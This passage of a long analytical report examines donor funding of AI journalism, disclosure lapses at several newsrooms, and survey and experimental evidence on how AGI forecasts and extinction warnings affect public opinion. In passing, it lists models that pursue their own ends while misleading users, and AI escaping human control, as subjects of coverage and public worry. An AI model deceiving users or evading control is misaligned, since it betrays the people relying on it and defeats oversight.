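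| Selection | Tarbell, then the newsroom | Tarbell may prefer applicants who share its donors' worries |
| Training | Tarbell | Readings and speakers may shape which risks fellows take seriously |
| Beat | The newsroom, within AI | The newsroom publishes more about AI than it would have paid for itself |
| Editing | The newsroom | A fellow or an editor may avoid annoying a source of future money |
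| Disclosure | The newsroom, at Tarbell's request | Readers may not learn who paid |

*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell's work and the other between Tarbell and the newsrooms it supports. Neither can remove Tarbell's influence over selection and training, because Tarbell's job is to choose and teach fellows.

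Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But people disagree about what someone who understands AI would believe. In its appeal to donors on Manifund, Tarbell lists journalists' scepticism about transformative AI as an obstacle to good coverage, and attributes it mainly to how few of them have studied the evidence. A selector who holds that view could honestly mistake a well-informed sceptic for an uninformed one. The newsroom's own interview offers some protection, since an editor can turn down anyone who looks like a campaigner.

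The most certain effect is on the choice of beat, because Tarbell pays for reporting on AI and not on housing or schools. Tarbell says openly in its appeal that it wants AI covered with at least the urgency of climate change. Its newer grants to newsrooms are more specific about subjects. Roush lists priorities including the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, reports of AI incidents, and AI's "transformative potential". An investigation of how AI safety donors influence politics might qualify under lobbying, but Abu-Fadel describes that priority as the influence of AI companies and political groups aligned with them.

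These newer grants run from $50,000 to $500,000, and multimillion-dollar awards are possible. They could create more dependence than a nine-month fellowship, because a newsroom that has built an investigative team around a grant must find the salaries elsewhere or dismiss people when the money ends. Kevin Roose, whose show received $480,000, said that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions when it worked with his co-host's newsletter. That is reassuring about direct interference, but an editor who fears losing a grant may still self-censor.

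A publication can also stop depending on an outside funder. The owner of the newsletter Understanding AI told subscribers in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* that their money now paid the salary of Kai Williams, a reporter whom Tarbell had supported until then.

Transformer, Tarbell's own publication, discloses its views and its funding. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* says the editors believe that AI which radically reshapes society may be near and could pose large-scale risks. It also names Coefficient as their main funder and promises to disclose the relationship whenever they report on a funder or interview someone who works for one. Transformer's readers can take all this into account, but readers of NBC News can do so only if NBC supplies the information.

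The Pulitzer Center's AI courses have different donors: the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation, the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, and other foundations and individuals. IBM, whose name the lab carries, sells AI. A critic could also argue that the courses' emphasis on harm to communities suits foundations concerned with inequality. This argument has the same form as the one against Tarbell, and a critic would need the same evidence to support it. Two differences from Tarbell count in the Pulitzer Center's favour. Its courses do not place reporters on other newsrooms' staff and, as far as its list of supporters shows, it does not rely on one donor for most of its known funding.

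### NBC News, OpenAI and a late disclosure

The argument over Tarbell's money became public because of a story about OpenAI. On 10 October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported an accusation against the company by Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy non-profit with three full-time employees. Calvin said OpenAI had used intimidation to undermine SB 53, a California bill on transparency in advanced AI, while legislators were still debating it. He also alleged that the company was using its court battle with Elon Musk as a pretext. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog The Midas Project, had also received a subpoena (a legal demand for documents). He recalled being asked what his group had said to every former employee, congressional office and potential investor it had spoken to. Futurism, which reports his account, cites an NBC News finding from that month that at least seven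 non-profits were involved.

A Tarbell fellow wrote the NBC story. It described the Future of Life Institute, which had given money to Tarbell, as one of OpenAI's targets. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about this connection, and that NBC added a disclosure to the article without announcing the change.

OpenAI was right about the disclosure. Readers should know when an organisation that a story presents as a victim has helped to pay the story's author, and NBC should have told them on the first day. That holds even though the institute's recorded $150,000 was less than 2% of the roughly $8.3 million that Tarbell had received by the end of 2025, and went to the centre rather than to the reporter. But the omission does not make the story false. Calvin had already described Encode's subpoena in public, and Tani reports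 that OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting rather than to the reporting itself.

Around the time that Tani began asking about Tarbell, the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published its own investigation, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reviewed articles by the 2025 class of fellows and concluded that tech donors were paying to place reporters who amplified their concerns. It also noted that NBC had taken on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Funding one reporter can bring an outside donor more influence when a newsroom is cutting staff, because that reporter makes up a larger share of those who remain.

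Tani's report, published in Semafor on 7 December, described the complaint to NBC and the critics' wider argument that newsrooms accept free labour from the fellowship and in return tilt coverage towards one side of a political dispute. OpenAI declined to comment. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that the centre never directs assignments or angles, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit reporting instead of answering its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient's director of communications, said that Coefficient had no involvement in coverage decisions. She had previously been executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows.

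People at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervise fellows, but none would discuss the arrangement on the record. This reticence is a problem because the arrangement depends on openness. Tani credited fellows with scoops, including stories favourable to AI and stories critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but he still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His own outlet had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A specialist in the ethics of non-profit media declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

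### What the Washington Examiner counted

The Examiner's main finding is that AI safety and regulation were "among the topics that appeared most frequently" in the fellows' articles. The article gives no number of stories, no definition of either topic and no figure for how often they appeared. It also doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters. Tarbell pays its fellows to cover AI, and much of the AI news in 2025 was about regulation, so their colleagues may have written about it just as often.

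The examples also fit the argument poorly. They include cheating, bigotry in AI models, deepfakes, the energy use of data centres, and models that pursue their own ends while misleading users. Only misleading models are a particular concern of donors who worry about catastrophe. The others are ordinary subjects for a technology desk, and content analyses found that the press as a whole covered harms to society and to people's rights far more often than existential risk. The Examiner did find positive stories, but discounted them because the same reporters also wrote negative ones, which would be true of almost any reporter.

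A year later the newsletter amuse on X made a similar mistake with a smaller sample. It reported that four Tarbell fellows at four outlets had published articles about the head of Nvidia on 10 November 2026, the day after Transformer's editor called for his resignation. It called this "one message". By its own account there were 24 fellows and the subject had been in the news for nearly two weeks. If each fellow wrote about such a story once every six working days, four would do so on an average day. The four articles also differed, by the newsletter's description, since one explained who a particular person was.

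The newsletter makes a better point about sources. Two of the fellows quoted the same expert, whose think tank lists Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. A newsroom could disclose its own funding correctly and still leave readers unaware that the reporter and the independent expert shared a donor.

### A test that could detect bias

A better study would compare fellows' articles with articles on AI by other reporters on the same desk in the same months, so that both groups had the same editors, readers and news. Researchers would remove the bylines so that coders did not know which articles were by fellows. The coders would record each article's subject and tone, whether it mentioned catastrophic risk, whether the company had a chance to reply, and which experts it quoted. The researchers could then check whether those experts also received money from Tarbell's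 donors.

Counting articles by subject would show whether fellows write about safety more often than their colleagues. A higher count would not prove bias, since an editor may have taken the fellow to cover safety. Knowing who proposed each story would help. Comparing articles about the same event, such as the launch of GPT-6 Astra, would show whether fellows treat the same facts differently, which is closer to what the critics allege.

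Articles from one class of fellows would be enough to detect a strong slant. Suppose that 16 fellows each write one article a week for 39 weeks, or 624 in all, that their colleagues write as many, and that 30% of the colleagues' articles mention catastrophic risk. If every article were independent, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the fellows' true rate were about 37.5%. But articles by the same reporter resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + (39 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.9, so each group's 624 articles provide about as much information as 215 independent ones. The fellows' true rate would then have to be about 43% for the same chance of detection. Such a study could easily miss a mild slant, so researchers should pool several classes.

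A difference between fellows and other reporters could come from how the fellows were selected or from their training. The fellows' earlier articles would help separate the two, if they had covered AI before. The comparison could also miss a real effect, because a persuasive fellow may change how colleagues write and so make the two groups look alike. Comparing newsrooms with and without a fellow would deal with this.

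Coders should also check accuracy, since fellows might mention risks more often simply because they know more. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote on Manifund that the Tarbell reporters who interviewed him had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists he had dealt with. He was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time, so his praise is weak evidence. Still, critics and supporters could both accept better-informed reporting as a good effect, and a study of tone alone would miss it.

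### Money from AI companies

In spring 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily internet talk show about the technology business. *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) gives the reported price as the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars and the audience as around 70,000 viewers an episode. Even $100 million would be nearly four times the total that Manifund's database records for Tarbell.

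The contract includes a commitment to editorial independence. OpenAI's Chris Lehane defended it in Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026), arguing that the show would be more effective the more people recognised it as independent. This gives OpenAI a reason to leave the hosts alone, but it also makes independence a means to an end that OpenAI has chosen. An owner controls the budget and usually hiring, and can close the show. TBPN cannot leave this arrangement the way a newsroom can give up a Tarbell fellow if it dislikes the terms.

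Futrelle, a critic of the purchase, considers the show's interviews soft and thinks it had little independence to lose. If so, its tone may hardly change. Anyone could test this by counting guests from rival companies, critical questions about OpenAI and mentions of the lawsuits against it in episodes from before and after the sale.

OpenAI funds local news through the American Journalism Project, which supports non-profit newsrooms. In 2023, OpenAI gave the project $5 million and another $5 million in credits for its technology. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reports a further $5 million and $3 million in credits over two years, which brings the total to $10 million in cash and $8 million in credits. The first deal funded grants to 31 newsrooms, which built tools for purposes including fundraising, translation and data analysis.

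An OpenAI executive described these partnerships as a matter of mission, not commerce. They may still be good business, because a newsroom that relies on free credits for its daily work is likely to become a paying customer when the credits run out. It may also hesitate to alienate its supplier. The risk to AGI coverage is small for now, since local non-profits seldom write about AGI. The American Journalism Project does better than Tarbell on disclosure, because its *Our supporters* names everyone who has given $5,000 or more, while Tarbell's threshold is $10,000.

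Some publications have taken money from both Tarbell and AI companies. The Seattle Times is a Tarbell partner and belongs to the Lenfest Institute's programme, which OpenAI and Microsoft support. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that the newspaper planned to use AI from that programme in its advertising sales. Time, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows, licensed its 101-year archive to OpenAI in June 2024. That same week, the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement (ABC News, *News nonprofit sues ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for 'exploitative' copyright infringement*).

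Publishers have a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies that license their work, and to want companies they are suing to look bad. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI since late 2023. In July 2026 it joined 16 other media organisations in asking a federal court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Inquirer is a member of the Lenfest programme, and it published this story even though OpenAI helps to fund it. One article proves little about whether such funding affects coverage.

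Axios has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which also funds new Axios local editions in cities such as Pittsburgh and Kansas City. Axios discloses this at the end of its story on the American Journalism Project. Its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, explained the decision to Columbia Journalism Review by saying that if the payment seems fair, "you say yes". Axios was also among the outlets that put OpenAI's phrase about the AGI era in a headline, but one headline isn't enough to tell whether the money influenced that choice.

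A researcher could test whether licensing deals affect coverage by following many outlets over time. Suppose 40% of articles about OpenAI are negative in each of two groups of outlets. One group then signs licensing deals with OpenAI, and its share of negative articles falls to 35%, while the other group's rises to 45%. The deals would appear to have reduced negative coverage by 10 percentage points, provided the two groups' shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Coverage of Anthropic at the same outlets would be a useful check, because a deal with OpenAI should not make an outlet more favorable to OpenAI's competitor. Outlets that are suing OpenAI could form a third group.

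### An investor's philanthropy at the Guardian

Philanthropic money and industry money can be hard to tell apart. In February 2026 the Guardian began "Reworked", a series on AI and work, with support from Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Omidyar Network had announced in April 2024 that it owned nearly 50,000 shares in Anthropic. The Guardian did not at first disclose this in the series, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian's Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest*. It later added a note that mentioned the shares but not the size of the holding.

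The Daily Caller is a conservative outlet, and the critics it quotes come from conservative campaign groups. It identifies no article that favours Anthropic. The Guardian told the outlet that the series was fully independent of its funders, and Omidyar Network cited the same assurance.

The conflict could push coverage in either direction. Stories about AI replacing workers could hurt Anthropic by encouraging regulation, or help it by making its product seem powerful. Readers can weigh this only if they know about the shares, and both the Guardian and NBC told them late. A newsroom could prevent late disclosure by checking, before publication, whether a funder has a stake in any company or organisation the story covers, and by reporting any stake and its size near the top.

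## What readers do with a predicted date

A reader who sees a date for AGI in the news may adopt it, disbelieve it or soon forget it. Researchers have studied this by asking people when they expect advanced AI to arrive, and by giving randomly chosen groups different dates and comparing the groups' answers afterwards.

### The dates people already have in mind

In 2023 the median American adult expected AI to have "general intelligence" in two years, and expected human-level AI, sentient AI and superintelligence in five. These figures come from *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of surveys by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation. The institute didn't define the terms, so respondents had to interpret them for themselves. That may be why the median date for general intelligence was three years earlier than the one for human-level AI, and why human-level AI and superintelligence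 had the same date. Without a definition of general intelligence, nobody can say whether the two-year forecast failed in 2025.

The experts in the AI Impacts survey were given a definition of human-level AI, while members of the public each had to decide what "human-level" meant. A reporter who put the public's five years next to the experts' 2047 and wrote that the public expects human-level AI 19 years sooner would therefore be comparing answers to different questions.

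In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked about a more specific event. They invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults and received 1,026 completed questionnaires between June and October 2024. Respondents first chose whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Those who said yes then picked the period when they expected this to happen. They were asked about other developments in the same way.

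| Development | Within 10 years | 11–20 years | Over 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |

According to the paper's abstract, Swedes projected AGI "beyond 20 years", but only one in twenty chose that answer. The median depends on whether the people who answered "never" are included. If they are, the median Swede expects that AI will never do all jobs. Among only those who expect this to happen, the median is 11 to 15 years.

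More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI that can do every job (28%). These answers can be consistent, since "all types of jobs" includes physical work such as plumbing, which a superintelligent system might be unable to do. But they suggest that many respondents don't picture AI's progress as forecasters usually do, with human-level ability first and superintelligence later.

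The closest question put to experts was about every occupation, and Grace and colleagues found a combined forecast of a 10% chance by 2037. That figure is a probability, so it can't be compared directly with the 13% of Swedes who expected the event within ten years, which is a share of people. If every expert gave a 10% chance by 2037, none of them would tick a box stating that it will happen by then. Likewise, a Swede who thought the chance was 40% would probably have ticked "will not". The comparison shows little more than that both groups doubt machines will soon do every job.

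A more recent survey covers jobs instead of AGI. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers in March 2026 how likely they were to lose their own job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. Workers who did not use AI in their jobs gave an average of 18%, but 53% of them put the chance below 5%. A minority with very high answers pulled the average up. A headline reporting that workers see a one-in-five chance of losing their jobs to AI would give the average correctly but would match few workers' answers.

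### An experiment with three dates

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested how a predicted date affects readers. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The control group saw no date. The results appeared in *The Journal of Politics* in 2025, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reproduces the abstract.

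UC Merced's longer account, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), describes the texts respondents read. Each said that experts predicted advances in machine learning and robotics that could replace workers ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Respondents then estimated when automation would reach their own jobs and other people's, stated their confidence in those estimates and rated their worry about job loss. They also gave their views on policies, including universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), retraining, limits on automation and more money for AI research.

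Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological account of how distance in time affects judgement. The 2026 text did not alarm people most or make them keenest on government action, although both would be expected if nearer events feel more concrete.

| Outcome | Any date, compared with no date | Earlier dates, compared with later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about job loss from technology | Modestly higher | No general increase |
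| Expected date of job loss | Somewhat earlier | No meaningful change |
| Support for basic income, retraining and limits on automation | No effect found | No increase |

UC Merced calls the changes in concern slight or modest but gives no figures. It says that the control group received no timeline, but not what, if anything, its members read. If they read the same warning without a date, then adding the date raised concern. If they read nothing about job loss, the warning alone could explain the whole difference.

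The public accounts disagree about which date worried people most. UC Merced states early in its article that shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious, but later states that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reported that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one.

That last step is a common statistical mistake. A significant difference between the 2060 group and the control group does not mean that the 2060 group differed from the 2026 group. Suppose, with invented figures and four equal groups of 610, that 50% of the control group were worried, against 55% of those who read 2026, 54% of those who read 2030 and 56% of those who read 2060. A gap between two groups must be about 5.6 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 2060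 group's six-point gap from the control group is significant, but the 2026 group's five-point gap is not. Combining the three groups that read a date gives an average gap of five points, which is significant because the threshold falls to about 4.6 points with the larger group. The 2026 and 2060 groups differ by only one point, which could easily be chance.

These invented figures reproduce the full reported pattern even though the date has no real effect in them. The lone significant result for 2060 is also weak evidence because three dates and at least six outcomes give eighteen or more comparisons with the control group, and about one of those would come out significant by chance even if the texts did nothing. The safest version to repeat is the abstract's, which is that any date raised concern when the groups were pooled, and earlier dates did not generally raise it more than later ones.

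### What the study could have detected

A null result means the researchers found no statistically significant difference. There may be no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one, so a reader needs to know how large an effect the study would probably have detected.

The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that eight out of ten such studies would detect a true difference of a given size. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is split evenly, with n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference detectable at 80% power is about 2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ n). The 0.25 is the variance of an evenly split answer. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% power. With 610 people in each group, the smallest detectable difference is 0.080, or eight percentage points.

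| True difference between two groups of 610 | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 11% |
| 4 points | 29% |
| 6 points | 55% |
| 8 points | 80% |
| 10 points | 94% |

Comparing all 1,830 people who read a date with the 610 who did not lowers the smallest difference that can be reliably detected from eight points to about six and a half. This may be why, apart from the 2060 result, concern rose significantly only when Menon and Zhang pooled the groups. Answers on a rating scale also carry more information than a yes or no. On such a scale, a comparison of two groups of 610 can reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small.

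So the experiment's results make a large effect very unlikely. If reading "2026" instead of "2060" had raised support for basic income by ten points, Menon and Zhang would almost certainly have detected it. They would have missed a four-point rise, equivalent to roughly ten million American adults, about 70% of the time. To detect a rise that small with 80% power, they would have needed about 2,450 people in each group, close to the number in the whole study.

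A 34-year difference between the dates predicted in two texts had no detectable effect on readers' policy views. A single story that exaggerates a delay by a few years, like those about *AI 2027* in January 2026, is therefore unlikely to change many readers' policy views, though it still misinforms them about the forecast.

Other experiments on automation suggest the same. *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, summarises three earlier experiments by Zhang in which making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. GovAI's *Trend across time* describes a test that varied only the time frame. Researchers asked Americans whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, and randomly specified 10 years, 20 years, 50 years or no period. Agreement seemed to rise only slightly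 as the period lengthened. About a quarter of each group answered "don't know", and a date can do little to change the answers of people who have no view.

### Why the dates had so little effect

Menon and Zhang suspect that readers did not believe the early dates, and suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than imminent disruption. The Swedish survey, which ran a few months later, makes disbelief plausible, since 72% of respondents thought AI would never do all jobs as well as people. Someone who thinks that is unlikely to be frightened by a forecast that it will happen in two years. But the texts in the American experiment made a weaker claim, about a wide range of jobs rather than all of them, and Menon and Zhang did not test how credible respondents found the forecasts.

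Disbelief would also limit what the null result means. A predicted date can change someone's views on policy only if the person accepts that job losses will come sooner and then wants the government to act because of it. The texts barely shifted respondents' estimates of when job losses would come. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who come to expect AGI within two years, because it persuaded few respondents to expect that.

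The averages may also hide movement in opposite directions. Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn", but the median respondent to the Sentience Institute in 2023 already expected human-level AI around 2028. A predicted date of 2030 is later than such a person expects but earlier than a sceptic expects. Suppose half of a group expects an event in 2028, half expects it in 2060, and everyone reads a prediction of 2040. If each person moves a quarter of the way towards 2040, the first half moves to 2031 and the second to 2055. The group's average moves only from 2044 to 2043, although each person's date moved by three or five years. Researchers can check for this by asking people for their own date some days before they read the text.

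People may also accept the forecast but think that automation will happen to others. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026), a paper for the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, analysed the answers of 5,145 workers to a Pew survey from December 2022. About 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next twenty years, but only 40% expected one on themselves. Ford treats these answers as concern, but the question did not distinguish good impacts from bad ones, so a worker who hoped AI would make her more productive could also have answered "major".

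Frequent users of AI showed a smaller gap between what they expected for workers generally and what they expected for themselves. Among light users, expecting a major impact on workers generally raised the chance of expecting one personally by about 40 percentage points, and among heavy users by about 50. Ford concludes that using the technology makes people more likely to see the risk as their own. But the survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 35% of the workers counted as heavy users, so most of those heavy users must have had other kinds of AI in mind.

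Even if the gap is real, it explains only part of the result. It could explain why people aren't worried about their own jobs, but someone who expects AI to put other people out of work still has good reason to support retraining. Menon and Zhang asked respondents about both their own jobs and other people's, so comparing how the dates affected the two sets of answers would test this explanation fairly directly.

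Prior exposure is another possible explanation. By March 2024 Americans had lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT, and the control group had presumably seen much of it. One more warning adds little for people who have already heard dozens. Hartley and colleagues found that, among workers of the same demographic group and broad occupation, ten more hours of AI use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk of losing one's job. The researchers believe people are learning what the technology can do, but the workers whose tasks are easiest to automate may also use it more.

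For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an online experiment in which some of their 1,041 working-age British respondents were made to use generative AI. Using it did not make people feel more at risk. It improved their attitude to the technology and made them more supportive of progressive social policy. This fits poorly with the idea that direct use creates fear, although the experiment was much shorter than months of use at work.

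Haslberger and colleagues' finding also complicates the usual account of warnings, in which people become worried and then demand protection. In Britain, support for social policy rose without any increase in perceived risk, while in the American experiment concern rose but support for policy did not. A reporter or campaigner who measures success by how worried readers are could easily be measuring something that has little to do with what those readers want from government.

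The last explanation is that one short text is too little exposure. People get news repeatedly, from several outlets and through friends, while Menon and Zhang's respondents read one text once and answered straight away. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that a single survey cannot track how people's perceptions change over time. None of the other experiments on automation described here tests repetition either, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

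Disbelief and prior exposure seem the strongest of these explanations. Disbelief probably applies to people who think AI will never do such work, and prior exposure to those who had already absorbed the warnings. There is evidence that the tendency to see automation as other people's problem helps explain how much people worry about their own jobs, but no evidence that it helps explain their views on policy.

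### From March 2024 to late 2026

Researchers couldn't repeat the experiment unchanged today because one of its dates, 2026, has arrived. In March 2024, that date put disruption about two years away. An equivalent text today would use 2028, with 2032 and 2062 as the later dates.

Readers have changed as well. Hartley and colleagues estimate that the share of American workers using generative AI in their jobs rose to between 35% and 40% by the end of 2025. Readers have also seen headlines about an "AGI era". A forecast of AGI within two years probably sounds less far-fetched than it did in 2024, which should make it more persuasive, but people have heard so many more such forecasts that each one should also be less informative. The 2024 data can't show which effect is stronger. The 20% average fear of job loss in March 2026 can't show that worry has risen, because Hartley and colleagues asked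 only AI users that question in their earlier surveys.

The finding that policy views did not move is the one most likely to still hold. Zhang found the same thing before ChatGPT existed, and it still held 16 months after the chatbot's release. The effect on worry is less likely to have lasted, because it was modest even in 2024 and depends on how believable readers find the forecast. A new experiment would be better if it asked respondents for their own expected date a week in advance, recruited about 2,450 people for each group, and varied who makes the forecast as well as the year.

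## What warnings of catastrophe do to readers' opinions

Forecasts of AGI often come with a warning that the technology could escape human control or kill everyone. Some critics argue that these warnings do harm, whatever date the forecast gives, because fear of extinction draws concern away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis, and in 2024 two of them tested part of it on thousands of people. Other experiments have tested whether warnings change what people want from government or lead them to act.

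### The distraction hypothesis

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hanna and Bender made a similar case that year in Scientific American, asking readers to focus on AI's real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". Applied to readers, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have a limited amount of concern to give to AI.
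2. Stories about extinction take up some of it.
3. Readers of those stories therefore worry less about bias, misinformation and jobs.
4. Companies and governments come under less pressure and do less about those problems.

The argument depends on concern being limited, as time is. Readers can't spend the same hour on extinction and credit scoring, but worrying about one may not make them worry less about the other. Someone who learns of a new way AI could be dangerous may become more suspicious of it in general.

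Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct an institutional version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In this version, talk of extinction has four effects on business and politics that cause the distraction. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

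| Claimed effect of talk about extinction | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the nearly eightfold rise in funding for generative AI, to $25.2 billion |
| Technology executives dominate the debate and argue for self-regulation | Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, where they usually play risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies also respond to present scandals, as Google did when it took Gemini's image generator offline, and warnings of catastrophe would invite regulation |
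| Politicians write laws for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Their case is good on investment but weaker on legislation. Although the governor vetoed the bill, legislators had already spent time passing it, and critics say that talk of extinction wastes that time. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that present harms and extinction risk may sometimes need different remedies. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data may reduce present harms but do little to prevent extinction. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute.

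Their evidence that attention has not shifted comes partly from Grunewald (2023), *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*. According to their summary, searches related to AI ethics had grown or held steady, and AI ethics organisations still received funding. But interest in present harms might have grown faster without the debate about extinction, and search figures cannot rule that out.

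### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether readers' concern shifts. They ran three online experiments in 2024: one with 3,000 Americans in February, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and one with 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

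The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with a few opening lines. One group read only about AI as a catastrophic risk, another only about its present harms, and the third only about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

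Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the June study, they rated each outcome on three scales: whether AI could cause it (capability), how likely it was within ten years (likelihood), and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). The table compares people who read the catastrophe headlines with people who read nothing. P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P accounts for the many tests that came from Hoes and Gilardi's 69 registered hypotheses.

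| Rating | Study and scale | Change in points | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
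| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines worked as warnings. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up by one point. In February the same headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, whereas distraction would have lowered them, but the evidence for this increase was weaker in June.

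Only one result supports the critics. In the May study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. This could be a contrast effect, since biased hiring software may seem a smaller problem just after a headline about human extinction. The larger June study did not reproduce the fall. Its estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points with a margin of error of about 0.2, so a small fall in perceived impact is still possible.

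Hoes and Gilardi reasonably write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, but their paper's title goes further and states that there is none. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

The press release is also right that people were more worried about present harms to begin with. In the June study, they rated existential risks lower than present harms on capability and likelihood, but about equal on impact. Because extinction would be far worse than a biased algorithm, many people were probably expressing a general feeling about AI or had already given present harms the top rating.

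Rating scales are also a lenient test, because a person can give both dangers nine out of ten. The critics' complaint is about priorities, so the best test would make people choose between the two. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, and also measured support for AI policies and whether people signed a petition. In their article, however, they judge the distraction hypothesis only on capability, likelihood and impact.

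### Distraction outside the reader's mind

Newsroom space and legislators' time are limited, even if readers' concern is not. An editor who sends a reporter to cover a warning about extinction has one fewer to investigate welfare software. The loss is probably small in newspapers, where few AI stories mention existential risk, but a legislature may have only a handful of sessions on AI in a year. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*, a House of Lords committee in Britain called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The article itself adds that this distraction could mainly hurt poorer countries, whose present harms get little attention in wealthy ones.

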